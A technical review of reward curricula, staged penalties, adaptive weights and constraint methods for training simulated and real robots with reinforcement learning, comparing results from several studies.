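| Cheetah-run | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Fish-swim | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
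| Finger-turn-easy | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| PullCubeTool (arm) | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| PullCube (arm) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| PickCube (arm) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| LiftPegUpright (arm) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mobile robot | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

SAC's control score of 0.44 on finger-spin probably comes from a policy that hardly moves, rather than one that half succeeds. The scores fit a scale on which 0.5 means that task reward and penalty cancel out, and a score s corresponds to 1,000 × (2s − 1) points on the 2025 scale. If that is right, 0.44 becomes −120, almost the same as SAC's −118 in 2025, and TD3's 0.46 becomes −80. Staging raised SAC's score to 0.83, or about 660 points. The finger-spin result has now appeared in both studies, with both algorithms and with two versions of the method.

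On fish-swim, staged TD3 scored 0.38 against the baseline's 0.51, the largest loss among the control problems. But 0.51 is only slightly above the score of a motionless policy, so the baseline had not learned to swim efficiently either. The staged runs had a standard deviation of 0.22, and one bad run out of three could account for the whole difference.

TD3's discount factor, which is unrelated to the curriculum, may have mattered more than staging on some tasks. On reacher-hard, in which a two-joint arm has to touch a small target, the TD3 baseline scored −845 in 2025 and the equivalent of about +520 in 2026. Between the two studies, the group changed TD3's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99. SAC had used 0.99 all along, and its score hardly changed. Idling cannot explain TD3's very low scores in 2025, because it loses only about 80 points. These policies were making large movements and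 earning almost no reward for them, and a curriculum that delays the effort penalty does not fix that.

The group reports that staging raised the arm's success rate at a weight of 0.25 from 62.1% to 97.6%. Much of that gain probably comes from one task, PullCubeTool, in which the arm has to use an L-shaped tool to pull a cube within reach (ManiSkill, *mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube_tool*). Both baselines earned a reward of about zero there. If they never succeeded and the staged policies always did, this task alone would add 25 points to an average over four tasks.

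PullCubeTool is also where one would expect staging to help most, because the arm has to reach for the tool, grasp it, place it behind the cube and pull, and is penalised for movement throughout. In LiftPegUpright, which ManiSkill calls a simple task, the arm only has to stand up a peg lying on the table. Staging raised the average reward there by 0.05 to 0.07, well within the spread between seeds. On PullCube and PickCube, it lowered the reward slightly with both algorithms. When a baseline already learns the task, the first stage may leave less time for refining the motion.

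With a weight of 0.5 on the behaviour terms, staged training still succeeded more often than the baselines on the arm, but its success rate had fallen. At 0.75, every method's success rate was near zero. At that weight the behaviour terms count three times as much as the task, so staying still may be the best policy. If it is, changing the order of training would not help.

### The mobile robot

In a 2025 study, staged SAC was the only method whose success rate on the mobile robot stayed high at all eight weights. The staged policies and their baselines had fairly similar behaviour scores and differed mostly in the task part of the reward, so the staged robots arrived more often without driving much less smoothly.

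At a weight of 1, the training curves show that the baselines got stuck early while the staged versions kept improving. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the final scores alone, because a baseline that learned more slowly would also finish behind, but its curve would still be rising.

Staged SAC may have done better than staged TD3 partly because it switched later, after about 477,000 steps on average compared with 246,000. The switching threshold was −20 for SAC and −10 for TD3, which correspond to expected returns of 20 and 10. A robot driving along its path at top speed earns 0.25 points per step from the progress term, so about 50 steps of progress give an expected return of 10, even if the robot never reaches its goal. An expected return of 20 would take about 160 such steps, or a fair chance of the 100-point goal bonus. A robot that drives well but does not yet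 reach its goal could therefore meet TD3's threshold. In the preprint, the TD3 threshold was −6 and the switch came even earlier, after about 170,000 steps. Freitag and colleagues suggest there that switching later might help.

In results reported in 2026, the mobile robot's success rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8% with staged training. The gain is modest, since about a third of the attempts still failed. Staged TD3 earned less reward than its baseline but succeeded at least as often. Success rate is the more informative measure here, because a robot may earn more reward by lingering than by reaching its goal.

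### Which parts of the method matter

The method combines a trained policy, a store of old experience, a switching rule and a gradual change of weight. Freitag and colleagues removed or varied each of these in turn.

Resetting the networks when the behaviour terms are added tests whether the policy trained in the first stage matters. In 2025 experiments, the reset did lasting harm to the performance of staged TD3 on finger-spin, walker-run and cartpole-swingup. The replay buffer still contained successful attempts from the first stage, so those examples were not enough for a new policy to learn from once the penalty applied.

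In 2026, the same test on staged SAC gave a different result. Resetting the networks caused a sharp drop after the switch on finger-spin and PullCubeTool, but performance soon recovered to about the same level. The gradual rise in w is a likely reason. The new networks in the 2025 test were trained with the full penalty from the start, which is close to ordinary training, while those in the 2026 test began with almost no penalty and had 200,000 steps before it reached full strength, so they could relearn the task first. The algorithms and some of the tasks also differed, and the 2026 test had only two seeds.

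Emptying the replay buffer at the switch made little difference on the control problems in 2025. The preprint covered only those problems and concluded that the trained networks mattered, rather than the old experience. The workshop paper added the mobile robot, where emptying the buffer reduced success substantially. Freitag and colleagues conclude that old experience matters more in harder environments. The mobile robot must handle many maps and moving obstacles, and a fresh buffer would at first contain only a few of them.

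In the 2026 test, emptying the buffer made training less steady but led to a similar final result. The slow rise in w makes this test milder too, because the buffer refills with steps the policy takes while the penalty is still small. The test did not include the mobile robot, so it does not contradict the earlier finding.

The time of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. In 2026 the group compared the three automatic rules with fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps, on four control problems and PullCubeTool. All performed about equally well except the switch at 250,000 steps, which did worse but still clearly beat the baseline. Two of the automatic rules had the highest task reward, but only because they never switched to the second stage on fish-swim, so the policy never had to save effort there. In 2025 the automatic rule matched or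 beat fixed switches at 250,000, 667,000 and 1 million steps on three control problems, and reached good policies sooner.

A gradual transition seems helpful but not essential. In the 2025 mobile robot tests, changing the reward over 50,000 or 100,000 steps gave about the same success as an abrupt switch. In the 2026 tests, an immediate change and gradual changes of up to 200,000 steps all gave similar rewards, with a slight advantage for the longest. Abrupt changes did little damage in these tests, though Lee's concern about them is reasonable in general. The group attributes this to the task terms remaining part of the new reward, which means much of what the critic has learned still applies.

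### When the skill does not survive

Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that a successful policy from the first stage sometimes gets worse in the second. Cartpole-swingup, in which a cart must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, seems to be an example. At a weight of 1, all four staged SAC runs passed the switching threshold after about 84,000 steps, so their critics predicted a good task return. They finished with an average score of −79, about the same as a policy that does almost nothing. Staged SAC trained at a weight of 0.5 reached 725 on the same measure, so a far better policy existed and training had moved away from it. Freitag and colleagues also saw this task become unstable late in training, and do not think the curriculum specifically caused it.

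Staged TD3 on cheetah-run may be another case. In 2026 it scored 0.46 with almost no variation between seeds, which is consistent with a motionless policy. The first stage doesn't reward keeping still, so the policy probably stopped moving after the second stage added the penalty.

One possible cause is that the first stage doesn't discourage wasteful movement. In the preprint, TD3 policies trained only to run scored between −155 and −348 on cheetah-run once the scoring included the penalty, while a motionless policy scored −77. If a policy is that wasteful when the penalty is added, idling would score higher, and training may reach idling before it finds an efficient way to run. On finger-spin, the policies trained on the task alone scored 14 and 191, well above idling.

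This cannot be the whole explanation, because policies trained only on walker-run's task also scored below idling, and staged TD3 still learned to run there. It does suggest a simple check before raising w. A designer can score both the first-stage policy and a robot that stands still on the full reward. If standing still scores higher, a smaller target weight or a slower increase may be safer. Lee recommends tracking the success rate and each reward term separately throughout training, which would reveal a loss of skill even if the total reward kept rising. Keeping a copy of the first-stage policy takes almost no effort and lets the designer return to it if the skill is lost.

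The method also needs someone to sort the reward terms into the two groups. This was easy for the control problems, where the original reward was the task and the new penalty was the behaviour term. For the mobile robot, Freitag and colleagues tested their choice by training TD3 for 300,000 steps with different sets of terms. The goal bonus and progress terms alone gave the highest success rate, and adding terms for speed, smoothness or path keeping lowered it. Other cases are less obvious. For example, a penalty on tilting describes how a legged robot should walk, but it may also help the robot stay upright early in training. Freitag and colleagues leave automatic sorting to future work.

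All the tests took place in simulation. Tao and colleagues trained a policy in ManiSkill3 that picked up a real cube in 91.6% of attempts, so the choice of simulator is not the main obstacle to using a real robot, at least for the arm. The bigger problem is that the first stage gives a policy no reason to move gently. This does no damage in simulation, but hours of unpenalised practice could wear out a physical arm's motors or break something, so the first stage would probably have to stay in simulation even if the second did not.

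## What other ways are there to change the reward during training?

A designer can change the reward during training for two opposite reasons. Some terms describe how the finished robot should behave but hinder early learning, so the designer gives them a low weight at first and raises it later, as Freitag and colleagues do in their two-stage curriculum. Penalties introduced late can destroy a skill the robot already has. Other terms help the robot discover the task early in training but would distort its behaviour once it is skilled, so the designer removes them. If they stay too long, the robot can learn to exploit them.

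### Penalties in, help out

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) raised penalties gradually, several years before the two-stage curriculum. They trained ANYmal in simulation to follow commanded speeds, run fast and get up after a fall. Light penalties on joint torque and speed led to unnatural movements, and heavy ones made the robot stand still. So they multiplied the penalties, and the random disturbances, by a factor k that grew during training. The terms for the task itself, such as the error in speed, kept their full weight.

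The factor started at 0.3, and each training iteration updated it by the rule

k ← k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1. Under this rule, k reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect many other rising schedules would work about as well. The starting value needs more care, because if it is too high, the robot will stand still from the beginning. They say a designer can tune it by watching the first hundred iterations.

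This schedule depends only on the iteration count, so the penalties keep rising even if the robot has not yet learned to walk. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control in High-Dexterity Assembly Tasks*, Leyendecker, Schmitz and colleagues (2022) applied a reward curriculum to robotic assembly. They considered traditional programming too inflexible for complex assembly tasks.

On the real ANYmal, the policy that Hwangbo and colleagues trained followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller. It also used less mechanical power (78 W against 97 W). The existing controller was hand-designed, so this comparison tests the whole method, including a learned model of the motors without which the robot could not take a single step. We can't tell from it how much the rising penalties contributed.

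Rudin and colleagues gave ANYmal its task reward only in the last second of each episode, so they added a temporary reward to help it move in the right direction early in training. This reward equals the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the line to the target, so it is 1 for moving straight towards the target, 0 for moving sideways and −1 for moving directly away. They removed this term once the task reward reached half its maximum, which took only a few iterations.

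If the direction reward had stayed, a robot could have collected more of it by approaching slowly, because it does not depend on speed. The reward would also have penalised a robot for stepping back to get around an obstacle. Removing it preserves the original best policy, as potential-based shaping does, but lets the designer use a cruder guiding reward. The robot may still keep a habit it learned from the direction reward.

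### Finding a motion first and making it safe afterwards

Getting up from the floor is harder to reward than walking. A walking robot's speed can be checked against its target within a fraction of a second, but a robot that is getting up may have to lower its torso for several seconds before it can rise. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem in two with a method called HumanUP, tested on the Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid.

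The first stage rewards the robot for raising its body and head, standing on its feet and moving its left and right sides alike, with only weak penalties on how it moves. The robot learns to get up in less than a second, which is too fast and violent for a real robot. The program then stretches the recorded motion to eight times its duration, and the second stage trains a separate policy to follow this slower version under strong penalties. For example, the penalty for exceeding the motors' torque limits has a weight of 0.1 in the first stage and 5 in the second.

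Much else changes between the stages, as this table shows.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Getting up | Following the recorded motion |
| Speed of the motion | Under 1 second | About 8 seconds |
| Penalties on movement | Weak | Strong |
| Starting position | One standard lying pose, with some standing poses | 10,000 random lying poses |
| Robot's shape in collisions | Simplified | Full |
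| Ground and physics | Fixed | Randomised |

The two-stage curriculum of Freitag and colleagues continues training the same policy but changes what it optimises. HumanUP instead trains a new policy to reproduce the motion that the first policy found. The new policy learns by imitation rather than search, so the robot gets useful feedback at every step. Strong penalties hinder imitation much less, because the robot no longer has to explore to find out what to do.

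He et al. tested versions of the method with parts removed, starting the robot in poses that were not in its training. In the table, jitter measures how abruptly the policy's commands change while the robot gets up.

| Version | Getting up from its back | Rolling over from its front | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.3% | 94.4% | 0.56 |
| First stage only | 24.8% | 43.5% | 13.70 |
| Both stages, one starting pose | 65.4% | 37.3% | 0.75 |
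| Both stages, simplified shape throughout | 94.0% | 87.7% | 0.71 |

A version trained in one stage, with every penalty and source of variation present from the start, never learned to get up. He et al. attribute this to the strict penalties, but the single-stage robot also faced random poses, varied ground and the full collision shape, and it had no motion to follow. Training it with strict penalties while keeping everything else simple would have isolated their effect. The first stage alone also scored low, partly because that policy had practised mainly from one pose and had to get up from thousands of others.

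The version with the simplified shape did almost as well as the full method in simulation, but failed all five flat-ground trials on the real robot. Researchers have tested many reward curricula only in simulation, so those results may not carry over to real robots either.

On six outdoor surfaces, from concrete to snow, HumanUP got the real robot up from its back in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's controller. HumanUP also took about 6 seconds instead of 11, and it rolled the robot over from its front in 98.3% of attempts, which the manufacturer's controller cannot do. That controller replays a hand-designed motion and works on firm, flat ground. HumanUP was trained on varied terrain, so that training, as well as the staged reward, probably contributed a lot to its advantage on slopes and stone tiles.

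The approach assumes that a slower, gentler version of the discovered motion exists, but a standing jump, for instance, cannot be performed eight times more slowly. He and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage could find a motion that the second stage's penalties rule out, although they did not run into this.

### Letting results set the weights

In the methods so far, a person decides in advance how the weights will change. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second learning program, the teacher, to adjust the weights. After each round of training, the teacher receives the recent weights and the robot's recent scores on each reward term. It outputs a new weight between 0 and 1 for every term except the main one, which rewards reaching the target. The teacher's reward is the robot's score on the main term. The teacher and the robot's control program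 both learn with PPO.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a robot navigating narrow passages and on a small off-road vehicle crossing rocky ground. The vehicle earned 1,000 points for reaching its target. The teacher set the weights on four other terms, which rewarded progress and speed and penalised stalling and tilting. The baselines were fixed weights chosen by experts, randomly changing weights, and a conventional planner that does not learn.

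| Method | Navigation success | Off-road success | Physical off-road trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.67% ± 1.95 | 76.67% ± 2.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Expert weights | 80.32% ± 1.98 | 34.44% ± 9.56 | 2 of 5 |
| Random weights | 76.15% ± 2.74 | 12.22% ± 6.85 | 1 of 5 |
| Conventional planner | 71.01% ± 2.21 | 53.33% ± 2.03 | Not tested |

The paper's summary gives the improvement over expert weights as 2.35% for navigation and 122.62% for off-road driving, but the first figure is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative gain. Navigation improved by 2.35 percentage points (2.9% in relative terms) and off-road driving by 42.23 percentage points (122.6% in relative terms).

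The navigation gain is small enough to be chance, since the ranges overlap. The off-road gain is large, but the baseline level is unclear because the paper's table gives 34.44% for the expert weights, while its text gives a maximum of only about 20% in training. The physical trials also show a gain, but they are few. If the two policies were equally good, chance would still split their seven successes in ten combined trials this unevenly about one time in six.

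It is also unclear whether the vehicle benefited from changing weights or from better ones. Random changes did worse than fixed expert weights, so change alone does not help. But the teacher did not change the weights much. The weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and the weight on tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 before falling to 0.42. The weights on speed and stalling rose from a little over 0.5 to 0.65. Training a new policy with the teacher's final weights held fixed would be a simple way to check. If it succeeded as often as the policy trained with changing weights, the teacher would be better described as a way to tune weights than as a curriculum.

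The method is named after the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which eventually come off. In the off-road test, however, the extra terms stayed in the reward, and two of the four terms counted for more at the end than at the start. The final policy therefore still depends on a reward that includes the extra terms, and any exploits those terms allow remain possible.

The teacher earns reward only when the robot reaches its target, so it is not rewarded for preserving a behaviour term that the designer values for its own sake. It will keep the penalty on tilting only as far as the penalty helps the vehicle arrive. In simulation, the vehicle pitched by 6.06° on average with the teacher and 5.33° with expert weights. On the physical course, it tilted less with the teacher than with expert weights, but the angles varied widely. A designer who wants a gentle ride would have to add it to the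 teacher's reward and choose a weight for it, which is the original problem.

### Rewards for a task with many steps

In tasks with several steps, the reward terms that teach the early steps can overwhelm those that teach the later ones. An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, where they trained one-armed ANYmal robots, working alone or in pairs, to pick up a box and put it down somewhere else. Without enforced steps, robots tend to find shortcuts such as kicking the box to its destination.

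They divided the job into seven stages, from approaching the handle to releasing the box at the goal, and gave each stage its own reward terms. The program notes the stage at which each episode ended and then adjusts every stage term's weight, ρ:

- ρ ← min(Kρ, μ) if the term belongs to that stage
- ρ ← max(ρ/K, μ_min) if it belongs to any other stage

K is a fixed number above 1, μ is the largest weight allowed for the term, and μ_min is a small minimum weight. With a K of 1.01, for example, 100 consecutive episodes ending at the lifting stage would multiply the lifting weight by 2.7 and cut the others to 37% of their former values, unless the weights reached their limits first. Penalties on collisions and jerky actions stay fixed.

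If the robots get stuck at a stage, the rule raises the weight of that stage's terms until the robots get past it, then lowers the weight again. In one training run, the robots began to forget how to lift the box after they had learned to set it down, since the two movements are opposites. More episodes then ended at the lifting stage, so the rule raised the lifting weight, which a schedule that only moves forward would not have done. The robots then relearned how to lift the box.

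An and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones on a smaller task, in which the gripper had to reach four points in order. The first keeps a stage's reward at its maximum once the robot completes that stage. This gives the robot a reason to continue, but the accumulated rewards become so large that the small first rewards for the next stage hardly affect training. The robot stalled before the fourth point for about 3,000 iterations. The second rule drops a completed stage's reward to its minimum. The robot trained with it never got past the first stage, because finishing a stage meant losing a reward it had already learned to earn. A robot that lingers near its goal to keep collecting behaviour rewards has the same incentive.

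On the full task with one robot, the first alternative never succeeded in 500 simulated trials, while the new rule succeeded in 93.6%. The strongest of the other methods trained a separate policy for each stage and succeeded in 91.2%, only 12 trials fewer than the new rule. The new rule's main advantage over this method was speed. Its robots finished in 10.8 seconds on average instead of 13.3, and they needed less training. An and colleagues explain that a policy trained only to lift is not rewarded for holding the box in a way that makes it easy to carry. In the real world, a robot using the new rule completed 8 of 9 trials, but they did not test the other methods there.

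The rule adds only two numbers to tune, K and μ_min, but the designer still has to set a maximum weight for each stage term, and these weights range from 0.2 to 100. The designer also has to know the right sequence of steps in advance. That requirement is reasonable for moving a box, but the rule would not have helped with getting up from the floor, where finding the sequence was the hard part.

### A case where staging made no difference

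Changing the reward in stages does not always help. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained a simulated lorry to choose its speed, lane and following distance over 2.2 km of motorway. The reward subtracted €50 per hour for the driver, €0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity and €1,000 for a collision, and added €2.78 for completing the trip within 500 seconds.

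Their curriculum had three stages. The first penalised collisions, the driver's time and leaving the road. The second added the cost of electricity, and the third added the payment for arriving. They compared this with training on the full reward for the same total number of steps, and averaged each method's results over five trained models. They then repeated the experiment with each step's driver and electricity costs divided by the distance covered in that step.

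| Share of trips completed | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in euros | 44.80% | 10.35% | 7.15% | 2.50% |
| Costs divided by distance | 57.45% | 49.15% | 73.50% | 73.25% |

With costs in euros, the lorry slowed from 11.4 to 3.8 m/s when the electricity cost was added to the reward, and it never regained its speed. Dividing the costs by distance raised the success rate at least tenfold, with or without the curriculum, and the curriculum then made almost no difference. Pathare and colleagues conclude that the curriculum had no particular advantage in this setting.

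Dividing by distance penalises slow driving more heavily. A lorry that drives at half the speed takes twice as long, so its total driver cost doubles in the original version. In the new version, each second also costs twice as much, so the total quadruples. This helps to explain why the lorry sped up.

Crawling was probably not the best policy even under the original reward. In another experiment, Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arriving by 36, and the lorry completed 98.8% of its trips at about 18 m/s. The two policies can be roughly compared under the original payment of €2.78, using the paper's published averages. The fast lorry cost €3.58 per trip and crashed or left the road on 0.8% of trips, for an average loss of about €9 after the payment. The crawling lorry trained without a curriculum cost €6.64 per trip and crashed or left the road on 6.2% of trips, for an average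 loss of about €69. Discounting narrows the gap, but the fast lorry still loses less. The calculation omits penalties for near-collisions because the paper does not report how often they occurred.

If this is right, training missed a better policy, which a curriculum is supposed to help find. The curriculum probably failed because of the order of its stages. Freitag and colleagues teach the task first, whereas the lorry's reward for arriving was added last, after the lorry had already learned to crawl to reduce its electricity cost. At 3 m/s it covers only 1.5 km in 500 seconds, so it would seldom have arrived and received that reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this order than against staging in general. The second row of the table fits the two-stage experiments more directly, since staging also did little in those experiments when the baseline could already learn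 the task.

Raising the reward for arriving was the most effective change, although the training settings differed between experiments. A tenfold increase was not enough, and the lorry completed only 1% of its trips. A designer who saw no improvement from this increase could easily have concluded that the reward's weight did not matter.

### Advancing without the skill

Any curriculum that responds to results needs a test, often called a gate, for when to move on. A policy can pass the gate without having the skill it is meant to measure. Bora describes a case from training the simulated humanoid whose waist had twisted to its limit. The robot was supposed to learn to stand on one leg by following a reference motion, and the curriculum increased the leg lift each time the robot followed the current version closely enough.

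The gate averaged the error over ten joints and over the whole motion, and passed the robot if the average was below 0.25 radians (14°). The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, because the robot kept both feet on the ground. But the miss lasted for only about 30% of the motion and affected one joint in ten, so it added just

1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

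to the average. The recorded average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, far below the limit. If the other nine joints had followed the motion perfectly, the hip would have had to miss by more than 8 radians before the gate refused, which is more than a full turn. A further requirement that the robot should not fall made no difference, since a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

The curriculum raised the leg lift seven times, each time about as soon as its rules allowed. The gate never blocked an increase, so it had the same effect as a timer. Bora suggests recording how often a gate blocks progress, and distrusting any curriculum in which it never does. A learner that is good enough would also pass every time, so a gate that never blocks progress isn't necessarily broken, but it is a reason to check the skill directly.

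For this robot, Bora proposes using the largest error among the joints that the motion moves. The gate should also check the outcome by requiring the lifted foot to carry almost no weight for part of the motion. Such a gate can be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for half of the lifting phase, but the reference motion at half size kept it there for only about 30%. Bora therefore recommends playing the reference motion on the robot without learned corrections and setting the threshold no higher than the value it achieves.

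The robot could not have learned to stand on one leg even with a better gate, because the reference motion was impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so it would have toppled. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting positions and exploration, and none worked. A gate that did not advance would at least have shown earlier that something was wrong.

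Another easy check is to calculate what a robot that does nothing would score on the measure the gate uses. The gate that Rudin and colleagues used to remove their direction reward does well on this check. Their task reward is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance from the target in metres, so a robot that stops 1 m away earns half the maximum. With targets spread evenly between 1 and 5 m, a robot that never moved would average only about 15% of the maximum. The pick-and-place curriculum is also fairly safe because its stages depend on physical events such as gripping the handle, although An and colleagues found that an unstable grip could still count.

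A curriculum can also return to easier tasks unnoticed when training resumes from a saved network. Bora trained the humanoid in several sessions, each starting from the network saved at the end of the last. The saved file did not include the curriculum's level, which was stored in the simulator. By the end of one session, the curriculum had raised the robot's speed to 1.7 m/s. The next session started at 1.0 m/s and stayed there for 2,000 iterations, and the terrain level dropped from 5.6 to 3.5. The robot was practising easier tasks, so its scores from the two sessions were not comparable, and it got no practice at the higher speeds it had learned. Saving the level with the network prevents this.

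## Can limits or priorities replace some of the weights?

A weight sets how much of one reward term a robot may trade for another, but designers often have requirements that a fixed trade-off describes poorly. For example, a joint should stay within its range no matter how much speed the robot could gain by exceeding it, and an energy penalty should not stop the robot from walking. Constrained reinforcement learning makes the joint range a limit that the policy must respect. Gradient methods can give the task priority over the energy penalty at each policy update.

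### Turning a penalty into a limit

In a constrained problem, the designer takes some quantities out of the reward, treats them as costs and gives each one a limit. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

where J_reward is the expected return, J_cost is the expected discounted sum of a cost and d is its limit. Because the limit applies to an expected value, the robot may exceed it in one episode if it stays low enough in others.

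The Lagrangian method solves this with a weight that training adjusts. The policy maximises

J_reward(π) − λ(J_cost(π) − d)

and after each policy update the weight λ, called a multiplier, changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_cost − d))

where β is a step size. The multiplier rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls towards zero while the robot respects it. If the limit is 60 joules, the robot uses 100 and β is 0.001, λ rises by 0.04 per update. With an ordinary penalty, the designer picks a weight and finds out how much energy the robot uses. Here the designer picks the energy use and training finds the weight.

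The log-barrier method adds a term to the objective that falls steeply near the limit:

J_reward(π) + log(d − J_cost(π)) / t

For small changes in cost, this term acts like a penalty with a weight of 1/(t(d − J_cost)). With t = 100, the weight is 0.01 when the cost is 1 unit below its limit, 0.1 when it is 0.1 units below, and 1 when it is 0.01 units below. A cost far below its limit therefore hardly affects training.

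A limit can also select a compromise that no fixed weight would. In the earlier example of four policies, the cautious policy D earns 60 task points and loses 20 for smoothness, but it doesn't have the highest weighted sum at any weight. Suppose the designer allows a smoothness loss of at most 22. Policy B, which earns 80 and loses 25, exceeds the limit, and the idle policy earns nothing, so D is the best single policy that qualifies.

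The log barrier would select D, but the Lagrangian method might not, because at any moment it still maximises a weighted sum. Its multiplier would fluctuate around 3.2 while the policy switched between B and idling. Following B in 88% of episodes and idling in the rest meets the limit on average and earns 70.4 task points, but the final policy could be either B or idling, depending on when training stops.

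### Three reward terms for seven robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, showed that constraints could replace many of the terms in a long reward. They trained walking controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Their reward had only three terms, for following the commanded velocity, keeping joint torque low and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints covered what designers usually handle with penalties, such as joint ranges, body contact, sliding feet, foot height and the timing of the gait.

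Some of these limits cap how often something happens. The limit of 0.025 on body contact, for example, lets a part other than the feet touch something on up to 2.5% of time steps. Other limits cap an average, such as the limit of 0.2 m/s on the average sliding speed of a four-legged robot's feet.

The log barrier has a practical problem at the start of training. It is defined only while the cost is below its limit, and an untrained policy breaks many limits. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen each limit to fit the current policy:

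d_now = max(d, J_cost + αd)

With the paper's α of 0.02, a final limit of 10 and a current cost of 50 give a temporary limit of 50.2. As the barrier pushes the cost down, the temporary limit falls too, until it reaches 10.

Kim and colleagues used the same weights on velocity tracking and smoothness for all seven robots. They scaled the torque weight by each robot's mass and then adjusted it by hand, so it was the only reward coefficient they had to tune. They also changed several limits to suit each robot's size, and set the range of Atlas's hips by watching videos of it walking. Setting these limits also took some judgement, but a limit such as foot height in metres is easier to choose than a weight.

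Two of the controllers also worked on real robots, which walked over slippery slopes, stairs and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from one robot, Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025.

Kim and colleagues tested whether limits carry over between robots by training ANYmal C with settings tuned for Raibo, which weighs half as much. With a conventional 12-term reward, ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its hips far from their normal angles. With constraints, it kept its style and followed commands much better. A limit on joint angle or sliding speed means the same thing on both robots, but the size of a penalty often depends on a robot's mass and build, so the same reward weight can have a different effect on another robot.

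The constrained controller was less accurate than the conventional one on Raibo itself, with a velocity error of 0.498 against 0.359. Changing the shape of the tracking reward reduced the constrained controller's error to 0.367. That version had an error of 0.547 on ANYmal C, so it still lost some accuracy in the transfer.

They also compared the tuning effort on a simple trotting task. They needed nine rounds of training with penalties to stop body contact, reduce sliding and get the right gait, but three with limits, one for each problem. With penalties, they tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 for body contact alone, and one weight on sliding was so high that the robot did its task worse. The comparison illustrates the advantage of limits but does not measure it well, because the same people designed the method and chose the penalty weights. An independent engineer might have started with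 better weights or worse limits.

The barrier has its own settings, t and α. When t was 10 instead of 100, the robot stayed far inside its limits and did its task less well. When t was 1,000, unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. Kim and colleagues used the same t and α for all seven robots, which suggests that these settings need less adjustment than reward weights.

### Weights that react to the distance from a limit

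A Lagrangian multiplier may need many updates to become large enough to enforce a limit, and the robot can break the limit in the meantime. This matters little in simulation, but a heavy robot that learns in the real world could fall. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) presents ROGER, a method that recalculates the reward weights, or "gains", directly from how close the robot is to its limits.

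If pᵢ is the estimated size of penalty i and τᵢ its limit, the weights are

- on the task: 1 − Σ(pᵢ/τᵢ)²
- on penalty i: (pᵢ/τᵢ)²

as long as the sum is below 1. Suppose the robot may roll and pitch by up to 0.2 radians, and currently rolls by 0.1 and pitches by 0.05. The weights are then 0.25 on roll, 0.06 on pitch and 0.69 on the task. If the roll reaches 0.2, the task weight drops to zero and training works only on reducing the tilt. The estimates include a margin of three standard deviations for random exploration. ROGER calculates separate weights for each moment of the stride, so it can discourage tilting just when the robot tends to tilt.

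Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested this on a simulated 60 kg quadruped, repeating each method at least ten times. With ROGER, the robot reached 0.6 m/s and broke a limit once in 50,000 steps. With a carefully chosen fixed penalty, it reached about 0.3 m/s and broke a limit three times in 25,000 steps. With CRPO, a method that stops optimising the task whenever the robot breaks a limit, it also reached about 0.3 m/s but broke no limits in 25,000 steps. They report a 50% advantage for ROGER, but these speeds differ by a factor of two. When rewarded only for speed, the robot was no faster than with ROGER and tilted by more than 30°.

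In five trials, a real 60 kg robot then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour without falling, and reached 0.3 m/s. This was partly due to the controller, which generates a rhythmic gait with only eight moving joints and explores by trying a slightly different gait in each episode rather than adding noise to every action. The simulated baselines used the same controller, so it does not explain ROGER's advantage over them.

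ROGER's guarantees assume that the best gait incurs no penalty and that small changes in the policy have small effects. A tilt penalty roughly fits the first assumption because a good walker stays nearly level, but an energy penalty does not because every gait uses energy. Even so, a simulated one-legged hopper trained using ROGER with a torque penalty used 57% less torque and travelled 20% farther than with the standard reward, though ROGER could not reliably prevent falls.

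### Does energy have a natural limit?

Limits are less suited to energy and smoothness, which have no natural threshold. A motor has a maximum torque, but no particular number of joules separates acceptable from unacceptable walking, and using less energy is simply better. Once a limit is met, the Lagrangian multiplier also falls, so further improvement adds little to the training objective.

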